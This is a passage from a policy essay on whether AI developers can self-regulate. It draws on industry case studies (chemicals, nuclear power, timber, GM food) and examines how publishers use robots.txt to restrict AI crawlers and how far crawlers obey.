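Some developers, particularly abroad, may care little about what American customers and journalists think of them. In the matching game, one such company does little to stop the norm from spreading. If it never adopts, two committed companies still bring in the other three, and each adopter then has four adopting rivals and faces a penalty of 8 for leaving. The other five can therefore settle on publishing their policies while one company publishes nothing.

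A rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation is more fragile. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model. Users can remove its restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If such a model is capable enough for the forbidden use, one release can defeat the rule's purpose, which makes the model's developer critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

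The same problem arises with a slowdown, since neither Washington nor Beijing joined the companies' call in September, as Parekh noted. Amodei argues that the United States should seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls, and he thinks companies can slow down without giving up the American lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If they are right, American developers can stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than their lead, but they can only estimate its length, and a secret advance abroad could shorten it without their knowing.

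### Competition law

The six companies could escape a defection game by agreeing to adopt the restraint together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit competition. Each company may still decide on its own to hold back.

This problem reached court on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of what their customers were paying for. They say the companies made this agreement largely on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

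Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to rivals using an agreement among themselves as a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

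The suit shows that a fast cascade among four companies can look like a conspiracy. Nobody suspects a pact when people in a large crowd stop shaking hands in the same week, but when four chief executives take the same position in a day, an outsider can't easily tell whether they were responding to each other's public statements or had arranged it. A company could reassure its rivals by announcing that it will adopt a rule once two of them do, but a plaintiff might present that announcement as an offer to collude.

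Amodei anticipated the difficulty and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could begin without an exemption or legislation. They may both be right, but about different policies. A company can invite evaluators in or publish its test results without anyone's permission, but a shared limit on the rate of progress would be an agreement to compete less, and a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect it.

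A broad exemption also carries risks. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to protect established companies and their profits. Companies that could lawfully agree to slow down for safety could also use safety as an excuse to delay a cheaper product or keep a newcomer from catching up, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. A waiver would leave less room for this if it covered only named subjects, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and required the companies to publish their agreements.

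Competition law is much less of an obstacle to campaigners, who don't sell rival models. They can put the same demand to all six companies on the same day and publish a list of which have met it. Each company can then see what its rivals have done without speaking to them, and in a matching game that may be enough for it to decide whether to do the same.

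## What past industry self-regulation achieved

Competing companies have agreed on common rules many times, usually after a disaster or a campaign hurt their whole industry, and researchers have had decades to study whether the companies then behaved better. Chemical makers and nuclear utilities both set up bodies to police themselves, with very different results. Timber sellers accepted a standard that outsiders helped write. Supermarkets in Europe refused to stock genetically modified food, but its developers kept selling it elsewhere.

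### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident hurt all of them. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 30% of the public had a favourable opinion of the industry in 1980 and only 14% did in 1990. (This is Andrew King, not the Brayden King who studied boycotts.)

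The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada four years earlier. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

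Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

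King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law requires American factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated normal emissions for a plant's size and line of business, and treated the plant as dirty if it emitted more.

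Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before the programme existed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. When they looked only at companies that joined or left partway through, they found no significant change in either direction. The safest conclusion is that joining did not help.

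### Why a weak club attracts poor performers

Self-regulation programs that never punish their members appeal most to the companies with the worst records, because those companies gain the most from looking like every other member. Once they join, they have less reason to improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls these problems adverse selection and moral hazard.

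Suppose joining an industry's self-regulation program costs a company 2 a year in fees and paperwork. Membership deflects criticism, which is worth 5 to a dirty company but only 1 to a clean one that nobody was criticising. The dirty company joins, changes nothing and gains 3, while the clean company stays out. Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a member that hasn't cleaned up, and that such a member would lose 12 if publicly expelled. The dirty company would then expect to lose 6 by cheating, which is more than the 3 it gains, so it leaves.

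But if cleaning up costs 10, the company will just leave the club. Inspection has made the badge meaningful, but the air is no cleaner. The company will clean up only if staying outside the club costs it more than 7, perhaps because a large customer would leave or a government would fine it. Without that kind of outside pressure, inspection doesn't improve the industry.

The chemical companies only partly fit this account. Dirty companies were over-represented from the first year, but King and Lenox found no sign that more of them rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left. The association had imposed the programme on its existing members, so many of the dirty companies had presumably joined the association for other reasons, such as its lobbying. There is therefore stronger evidence that a weak club fails to improve poor performers than that it attracts them.

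### What later studies found

Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it, while the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

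In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same economists found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66 accidents. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but its size is uncertain because they differ more than fourfold. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, which may be why members acted on shared advice about safety but not about pollution.

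From 2005 the association required independent certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers were probably checking the management practices described in the codes, and a company can document its waste programme well without reducing its emissions.

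The association, now the American Chemistry Council, counts more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. In *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026), it reports that its members' employee injury rate has fallen by 26% since 2017. The report gives no figures for non-members, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement Responsible Care caused.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

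In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident told the utilities to set and police their own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government ones. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organization licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

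The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up. About a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to settle for ticking boxes.

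INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites earned a 1. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5, which INPO had not given since the late 1980s, meant that the plant would shut down. One executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

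Bad INPO grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the company they jointly own to insure their plants, charges top-rated sites less. No utility has ever left INPO. One that did would probably lose its insurance, which would cost it far more than meeting INPO's standards.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine their owners. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has no legal authority of its own, as GAO, the congressional auditor, explained in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). But if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

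Even with that backing, peer pressure could be slow. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO helped force out the utility's leaders only in 1988, after a shutdown of the plant.

The industry's record since then is good. At the end of 2024, the median plant was able to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows, according to the part INPO wrote of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It is harder to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every plant is a member, which leaves no outside group to compare, and the government was regulating the same plants throughout.

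Safety also saved nuclear companies money. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and cites a 1998 MIT analysis that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. As with chemical accidents, self-regulation worked best where companies stood to lose from their own failures.

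The public does not see INPO's grades. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had decided against publishing a warning because INPO had already alerted the utilities privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings anyway. INPO's officials argued that plant staff would be less candid if outsiders could read its reports. They may well have been right, but such secrecy prevents campaigners from singling out the worst performer.

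### Timber and Home Depot

Environmental groups, foresters and timber companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit. Independent certifiers inspect forests against the council's standards. They also audit the companies that handle the wood, so that a shop can trace a plank back to a certified forest.

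Forest owners had little reason to pay for this until buyers asked for it. The Rainforest Action Network therefore targeted Home Depot, the world's largest wood retailer, with close to 10% of the lumber market. Herrera's *RAN30*, the group's own history, describes a two-year international campaign. In March 1999, protesters and employees handed out rival pamphlets in the stores, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. That spring, a shareholder resolution asking the company to phase out old-growth wood won only 11% of the vote, according to Trillium Asset Management, which had filed it with another group.

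Three months after the vote, Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to prefer certified wood. The pledge did not require FSC certification by name, but BuildingGreen (1999) quoted a certification advocate who thought only the FSC met its criteria. In August of the following year, Lowe's, the second-largest home improvement chain, announced a similar policy, and BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* noted that the policy explicitly preferred the FSC.

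A buyer as large as Home Depot can get a supplier to certify its wood when millions of separate shoppers can't. Suppose a sawmill earns $1 million a year in profit, 40% of it from Home Depot, and certification would cost $200,000 a year. Unless another buyer took the wood on the same terms, losing Home Depot would cost the mill $400,000 a year, so it certifies. Its other customers then get certified wood too, even if they didn't ask for it. A mill that earned only 10% of its profit from Home Depot would lose $100,000 and would do better to drop Home Depot. Home Depot could therefore change its main suppliers much more easily than it could change how the world's forests are managed.

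By March 2011, all the framing lumber in 40 Home Depot stores around San Francisco had Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification, at no extra charge to customers, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bay Area Home Depot Stores Stock Up on Sustainable Wood* (2011). In the early 2010s, FSC certificates covered more than 150 million hectares in 80 countries. That was impressive for a voluntary scheme, but it was only about 4% of the world's forest, and most of it was in Europe and North America rather than the tropics.

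Certification has had mixed effects on forests. Allen Blackman and colleagues compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and could not detect any effect on deforestation. Daniela Miteva and colleagues, using similar methods in Indonesia, found less deforestation where loggers were certified. Certification cost the least for owners whose forests already met most of the standard, so some certificates probably went to owners who would have managed their forests well anyway.

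Home Depot seems to have changed little after its first concession. NRDC, an American environmental group, complained long afterwards that the company was still using its 1999 wording, had never defined "endangered" and had not committed to FSC certification. NRDC also reported that Home Depot's board opposed a later investor resolution on deforestation, while Lowe's, which had made its concession after Home Depot, responded to an identical resolution by agreeing to study how to remove deforestation from its supply chain.

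### Genetically modified food in Europe

In Europe, environmental and consumer groups, joined by farmers and religious organizations, campaigned against genetically modified (GM) food by pressing shops and governments rather than the developers. No seed company wrote a code of conduct under pressure from the campaign.

Activists had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s without attracting much notice. The first genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe in 1996, just as the public learned that mad cow disease could infect people, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following year. Neither event involved GM crops, but opposition to the crops rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Most of the protests in this period were small, but some were theatrical enough to attract reporters,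 including one in which activists dressed as superheroes occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto.

Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. The supermarkets lost little by doing this, because GM ingredients were only slightly cheaper to produce and shoppers noticed no benefit from them. Any supermarket that was the last to sell them risked a good deal.

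Governments also restricted GM crops over the same period. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in several of them the campaign had allies in government, such as Green parties. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crop, which was enough to block approvals across the union for years. Faced with different rules in each country, the companies came to support common European rules, which turned out to be strict. In 2018 European farmers grew roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, against more than 70 million in the United States.

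The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops almost closed Europe to the technology, but it did not stop the developers. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, while Europe was turning against it. Home Depot's suppliers could keep its business by certifying their forests. Monsanto had no comparable change to make because the campaigners objected to the product itself, so it sold its seed where people would buy it.

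### Inspection, penalties, buyers and law

| | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Large buyer | Law in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Members themselves; outside certifiers from 2005 | Embarrassment among peers | No | Weak | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Peer inspectors | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | No | A regulator that can act on each plant | Very good safety record, with no comparison group |
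| FSC | Independent certifiers | Losing Home Depot's or Lowe's custom | Yes | Weak | About 4% of forest certified; mixed effects on deforestation |
| GM food | Governments and retailers | Losing the European market | Yes | Bans and blocked approvals | Almost no GM crops in Europe; developers grew elsewhere |

Four cases can't separate these conditions cleanly, and they differ in other ways too. But none of them shows companies doing much against their own interest unless outsiders imposed consequences for refusing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly wrote that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He also thinks impartial checks are necessary, although Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that they aren't sufficient.

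AI developers have some reason to form a self-regulatory club. Nash, a policy researcher, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that people thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control, and many people now see AI that way. The leading AI developers are also few, as nuclear utilities were. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* described the 26 utilities of 2011 as a far more compact group than the oil industry. But the public knows AI companies by name, which was not true of chemical companies, and a developer known for caution might win customers after a rival's accident. Such a company has less to gain from protecting the whole group's reputation.

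INPO's system, in which utilities lend staff to inspect one another, would be hard to copy in AI. Government regulation limited competition between the early utilities, so these inspections revealed little of competitive value. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Google's laboratories would learn things that were very valuable to OpenAI. Evaluators who don't work for any developer suit AI better, much like the FSC's certifiers, who are independent of the timber companies. Anthropic has already promised to let some in.

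What evaluators examine matters as much as who they are. An evaluator who only confirmed that a company had a written procedure for testing dangerous models would be repeating what was probably the chemical certifiers' mistake. Evaluators would have to run the tests themselves, or at least see the results. Campaigners can run some tests, but only on released models. To find out that Responsible Care wasn't working, King and Lenox needed the emissions figures that the law already required factories to publish. No law requires AI developers to publish comparable yearly figures on the harm their models do.

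No club of AI developers has an insurer that can enforce its standards as the nuclear industry's does. Reactor owners must carry property insurance, but a developer can train and sell a frontier model without insuring against the damage it might do. If a law required such insurance, insurers would have a reason to demand inspections and charge careless companies more, though they would have little past experience to help them price the risk of a catastrophe. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework are much smaller than what a utility would lose if it could not insure a reactor. Developers also could not easily agree to punish one another, because four of them already face an antitrust suit.

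A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has no single customer with the influence that Home Depot had over its suppliers. A group of large banks or hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that would not admit evaluators. Because a developer usually sells the same model to everyone, its other customers would benefit too, as the sawmill's did. But buyers spread whatever rules they prefer, and the most powerful single buyer, the American government, penalised Anthropic in their dispute for keeping limits on military use.

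The GM campaign shows a further limit, that customers can reject a product without changing how it is made. If schools or employers banned chatbots, developers would lose sales, but nobody would train models differently, and a company shut out of one country could still sell in others. Campaigners who want a developer to change its product need to ask for a change it can make without losing the customer, as the FSC did with certified wood.

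*Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found evidence that government enforcement, the threat of boycotts and a wish to forestall regulation all helped to drive voluntary cuts in pollution. The oil spill commission collected examples of self-regulation failing when regulators stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the risk of falling house prices. Electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

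The commission also warned against letting one body write an industry's safety standards and lobby for it. The American Petroleum Institute did both, and an industry representative told the commission that its proposed standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. INPO stays out of lobbying for this reason. AI companies would run the same risk if they let their own trade group set safety rules.

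The threat of AI legislation is stronger in California than in Washington, where President Trump opposes regulation. Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that state laws could still lead to federal rules. If enough states pass different rules, developers may ask Congress for a single set, as seed companies came to support common European rules. But the federal rules could be weaker than the state laws they replaced, and companies would lobby for that.

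The nuclear industry is now a test of how well a club survives when government oversight weakens. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Several new reactor companies, many of them started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others told him they might join later. One, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

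A new AI developer would have similar reasons not to join a self-regulatory group that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set up. The reactor companies will at least need a licence from the NRC before they can sell power, and their insurers may insist on INPO's standards. By contrast, an American AI company needs no licence to train or release a model.

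## What publishers have achieved by restricting their content

American developers can train a model without a licence, but they need text, and publishers own much of the best of it. Since 2023, many publishers have told AI companies not to crawl their sites. They did this without anyone organizing them, and most used a method simple enough for a school website to use.

### How robots.txt works

A site owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. A short one might read:

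```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler that follows the rules fetches this file first. It looks for a group of lines that names it and, if there is none, uses the group marked with an asterisk. It then compares each page's address with that group's Allow and Disallow lines and applies the longest one that matches. Here GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should fetch nothing, and all other crawlers should stay out of the drafts folder.

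The asterisk group also covers OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, so this owner has refused one OpenAI crawler and admitted another. Anyone who wants to refuse AI companies one by one would have to identify many bots. The bot-tracking company Known Agents lists more than 2,000 AI-related bots, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

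Nothing on the server enforces the rules in a robots.txt file. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the specification for these files in September 2022 as *RFC 9309*. *RFC 9309* requests that crawlers honour the rules but states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

By then the file was 28 years old. Martijn Koster came up with it in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his site, and search engines adopted it without any official standard. The arrangement suited both sides. Search engines sent readers to the pages they copied, so most owners wanted to be crawled, and search engines lost very little by obeying the few who didn't. Chatbots disrupt this arrangement because they can answer from a page without sending anyone to read it.

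### Do Not Track

An earlier signal of the same kind, Do Not Track, failed. In 2009 privacy researchers proposed that browsers attach a line to every request to signal that the user did not want companies to track her. All the main browsers added the option. But it worked only if websites and advertising companies chose to honor it, and they made money from tracking and lost none by ignoring the signal.

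A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, spent years arguing over what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft turned on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that it no longer showed what users had chosen. Yahoo had honoured the signal but stopped in 2014. The working group closed in 2019, and in 2025 Firefox, the first browser to offer the option, removed it.

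California later required businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a signal that used much the same technology, and ignoring it could now lead to financial penalties. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour the signal.

Publishers are better placed than those browser users because they can see in their server records when a crawler ignores their restrictions, and they can sue over copying.

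### From named crawlers to a shared signal

In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how to block it, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. In September Google introduced Google-Extended in *An update on web publisher controls*. Site owners can list Google-Extended in robots.txt, but it isn't a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler still fetches the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it.

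OpenAI later told a standards workshop that it had "pioneered" this use of robots.txt, but called the method incomplete, partly because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears. In May 2024 it promised those creators a tool called Media Manager. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who said seven months later that they did not remember anyone working on it.

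*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a large collection of web text used for training. In less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt files to close off about 5% of its text, and their terms of service by then restricted nearly 45%. They restricted OpenAI's crawlers more than any other developer's.

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can turn a crawler away before it reaches a site. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that let sites charge for each crawl. By July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), it was moving from charging per crawl to paying publishers when an AI company used their content in an answer. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains have kept crawlers that collect training data or act for chatbot users off pages with advertisements.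 Crawlers that only index pages for search are still allowed.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with backing from companies such as Reddit and Yahoo, lets a site add a line to robots.txt that points to its licence terms, which might allow search but charge for training. Few news publishers have adopted it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found RSL licences at two of the about 500 publishers it covers.

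The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent nearly two years on a common vocabulary for publishers to state how AI may use their content. Its members have almost agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean, but they are still arguing about the uses in between, such as a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question.

On 30 October 2026, before the group had finished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed a proposal by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. A site adds a set of rules to robots.txt under an invented name that stands for AI training rather than a particular crawler. The site uses Disallow lines in that set to tell every participating company not to train on the pages listed. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back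 one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

The proposal has no official standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects it could become the usual signal anyway because of who supports it. She also points out that it lacks an equally simple way for sites to allow search but refuse training, which Google and Microsoft, who run almost the entire web search market, could have provided but did not.

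Publishers who have already refused AI crawlers will have to do so again, because under the new scheme neither a group marked with an asterisk nor rules against individual crawlers count as a training preference (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Meta has not committed to the signal, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

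### How many sites refuse

The answer depends heavily on which sites one counts.

| Measured by | Sites | Period | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerIndex | 6,368 of the 10,000 most visited websites | November 2026 | 16.8% |
| SEOmator, from Cloudflare's data | 4,468 robots.txt files | November 2026 | 21.5% |
| IPTC | About 500 news publishers | 2026 | 38.1% |
| Zhao and Berman | Top news publishers | Mid-2023 to 2024 | About 75% (any AI crawler) |

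The first row comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which originally gave 25.2%. That figure included 715 sites that blocked access to their robots.txt file. AnswerIndex removed those sites because, under the IETF's standard, a crawler that can't get the file may behave as if the site had no rules, even if the owner blocked it deliberately.

Sites are much more willing to appear in AI search than in training data. Only 6.7% of the sites in the AnswerIndex sample refused OAI-SearchBot. According to Deck, only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now disallow all bots except those on an approved list. They include Reuters and, since May 2026, The Wall Street Journal, whose list has more than 60 bots.

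*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers more, by a growing margin. If developers obey these restrictions, they could be left with less reliable news to train on. That would give them a reason to pay for reputable news, though the public may get worse answers in the meantime.

### Whether the crawlers obey

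Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obey robots.txt at Duke University. They recorded traffic to 36 websites over 40 days and identified 130 bots that gave their names. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Bots complied less as the file became stricter. Crawlers run by search-marketing companies obeyed most often, and AI search crawlers rarely read the file. Some of the apparent offenders were impostors using a well-known bot's name.

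They also cite a small earlier study of seven AI bots. Six belonged to companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, had made no promise and ignored the file. Companies that make this promise seem to keep it fairly well, so its wording matters a good deal.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the language committing its third bot, ChatGPT-User, to robots.txt. ChatGPT-User loads a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question that needs it, and OpenAI now says in its documentation that the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher, and Google has said since March 2026 that such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it.

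Most of the available figures on bots ignoring robots.txt come from companies that sell protection against them. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. For the first half of 2026, it reported that about 15% of AI page fetchers had reached forbidden pages on European sites. The 2025 and 2026 figures don't form a trend, because the later one is a share of bots rather than requests. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half the European sites that had refused them. TollBit counts any visit to a forbidden page, whether or not the bot's operator had promised to obey robots.txt. A bot that no site names in robots.txt will show no violations.

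Another widely quoted figure, from the AI visibility firm ScalePost, doesn't show whether crawlers obey robots.txt. Over 30 days, only 0.15% of requests from the four big companies' crawlers were for robots.txt files. But a crawler can read the file once, remember it for up to a day and fetch hundreds of pages while obeying every line.

Small publishers have found that technical blocking works better than asking bots to stay out. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes the experience of Bay City News, a local news organization in the San Francisco area, which then found a way to shut the bots out.

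### Whether publishers tipped

Publishers began blocking AI crawlers suddenly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reconstructed robots.txt files back to January 2023 and found that the share of pages blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, started to climb after OpenAI announced its name in summer 2023. The share blocking Googlebot, Google's search crawler, stayed flat throughout. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews an earlier study that found a surge in AI-crawler rules on popular sites, followed by slower growth.

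The surge slowed with most of the web still open. It looks like the top half of an S-curve, but a cascade past its tipping point should have spread to nearly everyone. The surge also has a simpler explanation than imitation. Thousands of site owners learned the name of a crawler to block at the same moment, and many may have acted on the news without caring what other sites did.

Norms may have tipped within smaller groups of publishers. In the IPTC's sample, 51% of publishers block no AI crawler and 24% block at least 21 of them, with relatively few in between. If each publisher decided on each crawler independently, more would probably fall in the middle. Large newspapers watch one another closely, and blocking seems to have become normal among them, while allowing crawlers seems to have become normal elsewhere. But a publisher that copies a ready-made list also blocks dozens of crawlers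 at once, so the pattern doesn't prove that publishers influenced each other.

Cloudflare's data may show a second surge. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) puts the share of files refusing GPTBot at 12.8% on 5 October 2026 and 21.5% on 30 November. But AnswerIndex found almost no change between 19 and 25 November. A change in the defaults Cloudflare writes for its customers, or in the files it scans, could produce a jump that size without any publisher changing its policy.

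### Why most sites stay open

Visits to news publishers that blocked AI crawlers before May 2024 fell by about 7% within six weeks of the block, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), which compared them with publishers that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did. Browsing records from a panel of American households showed a similar but less certain fall, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024.

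Zhao and Berman think the most likely cause is that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting their sites. The speed of the effect is a little puzzling, because blocking a training crawler mostly affects models that don't exist yet. Publishers that blocked crawlers may have differed from the rest in some way the comparison missed.

A 7% loss would be $3.5 million a year for a publisher that earns $50 million a year from visits. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, can accept a loss like that because its licensing deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. A local paper that earns $500,000 from visits would lose only $35,000, but AI developers are unlikely to negotiate with it.

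Blocking also achieves little for widely reported news unless nearly every outlet does it. Suppose 20 outlets report the same press conference and each has a 75% chance of blocking. The chance that all 20 block is about 0.3%, so a chatbot will almost certainly find the story somewhere and cite a site that stayed open. Each outlet that blocks gives the remaining ones more to gain by staying open, so publishers face the same incentive to defect as rival developers deciding whether to give up a profitable use. Blocking is more useful to a publisher with material nobody else has, because it can withhold an exclusive investigation whatever other outlets do, at least until they report it too.

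Even if every publisher restricted its content now, developers would still have older copies. They train on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that has been copying the web for years. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, but pages it copied before a site blocked it remain in the archive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found 353,000 robots.txt files naming CCBot on sites whose content was already in one large training collection, presumably because the owners objected only after the copying.

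A crawler that serves two purposes is the hardest to restrict. Googlebot gathers pages both for ordinary search results and for the AI summaries that Google puts above them. Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of the summaries had to leave Google Search or give up the excerpts under its links. Hardly any publisher can accept either loss, so it is unsurprising that Googlebot blocks have stayed flat.

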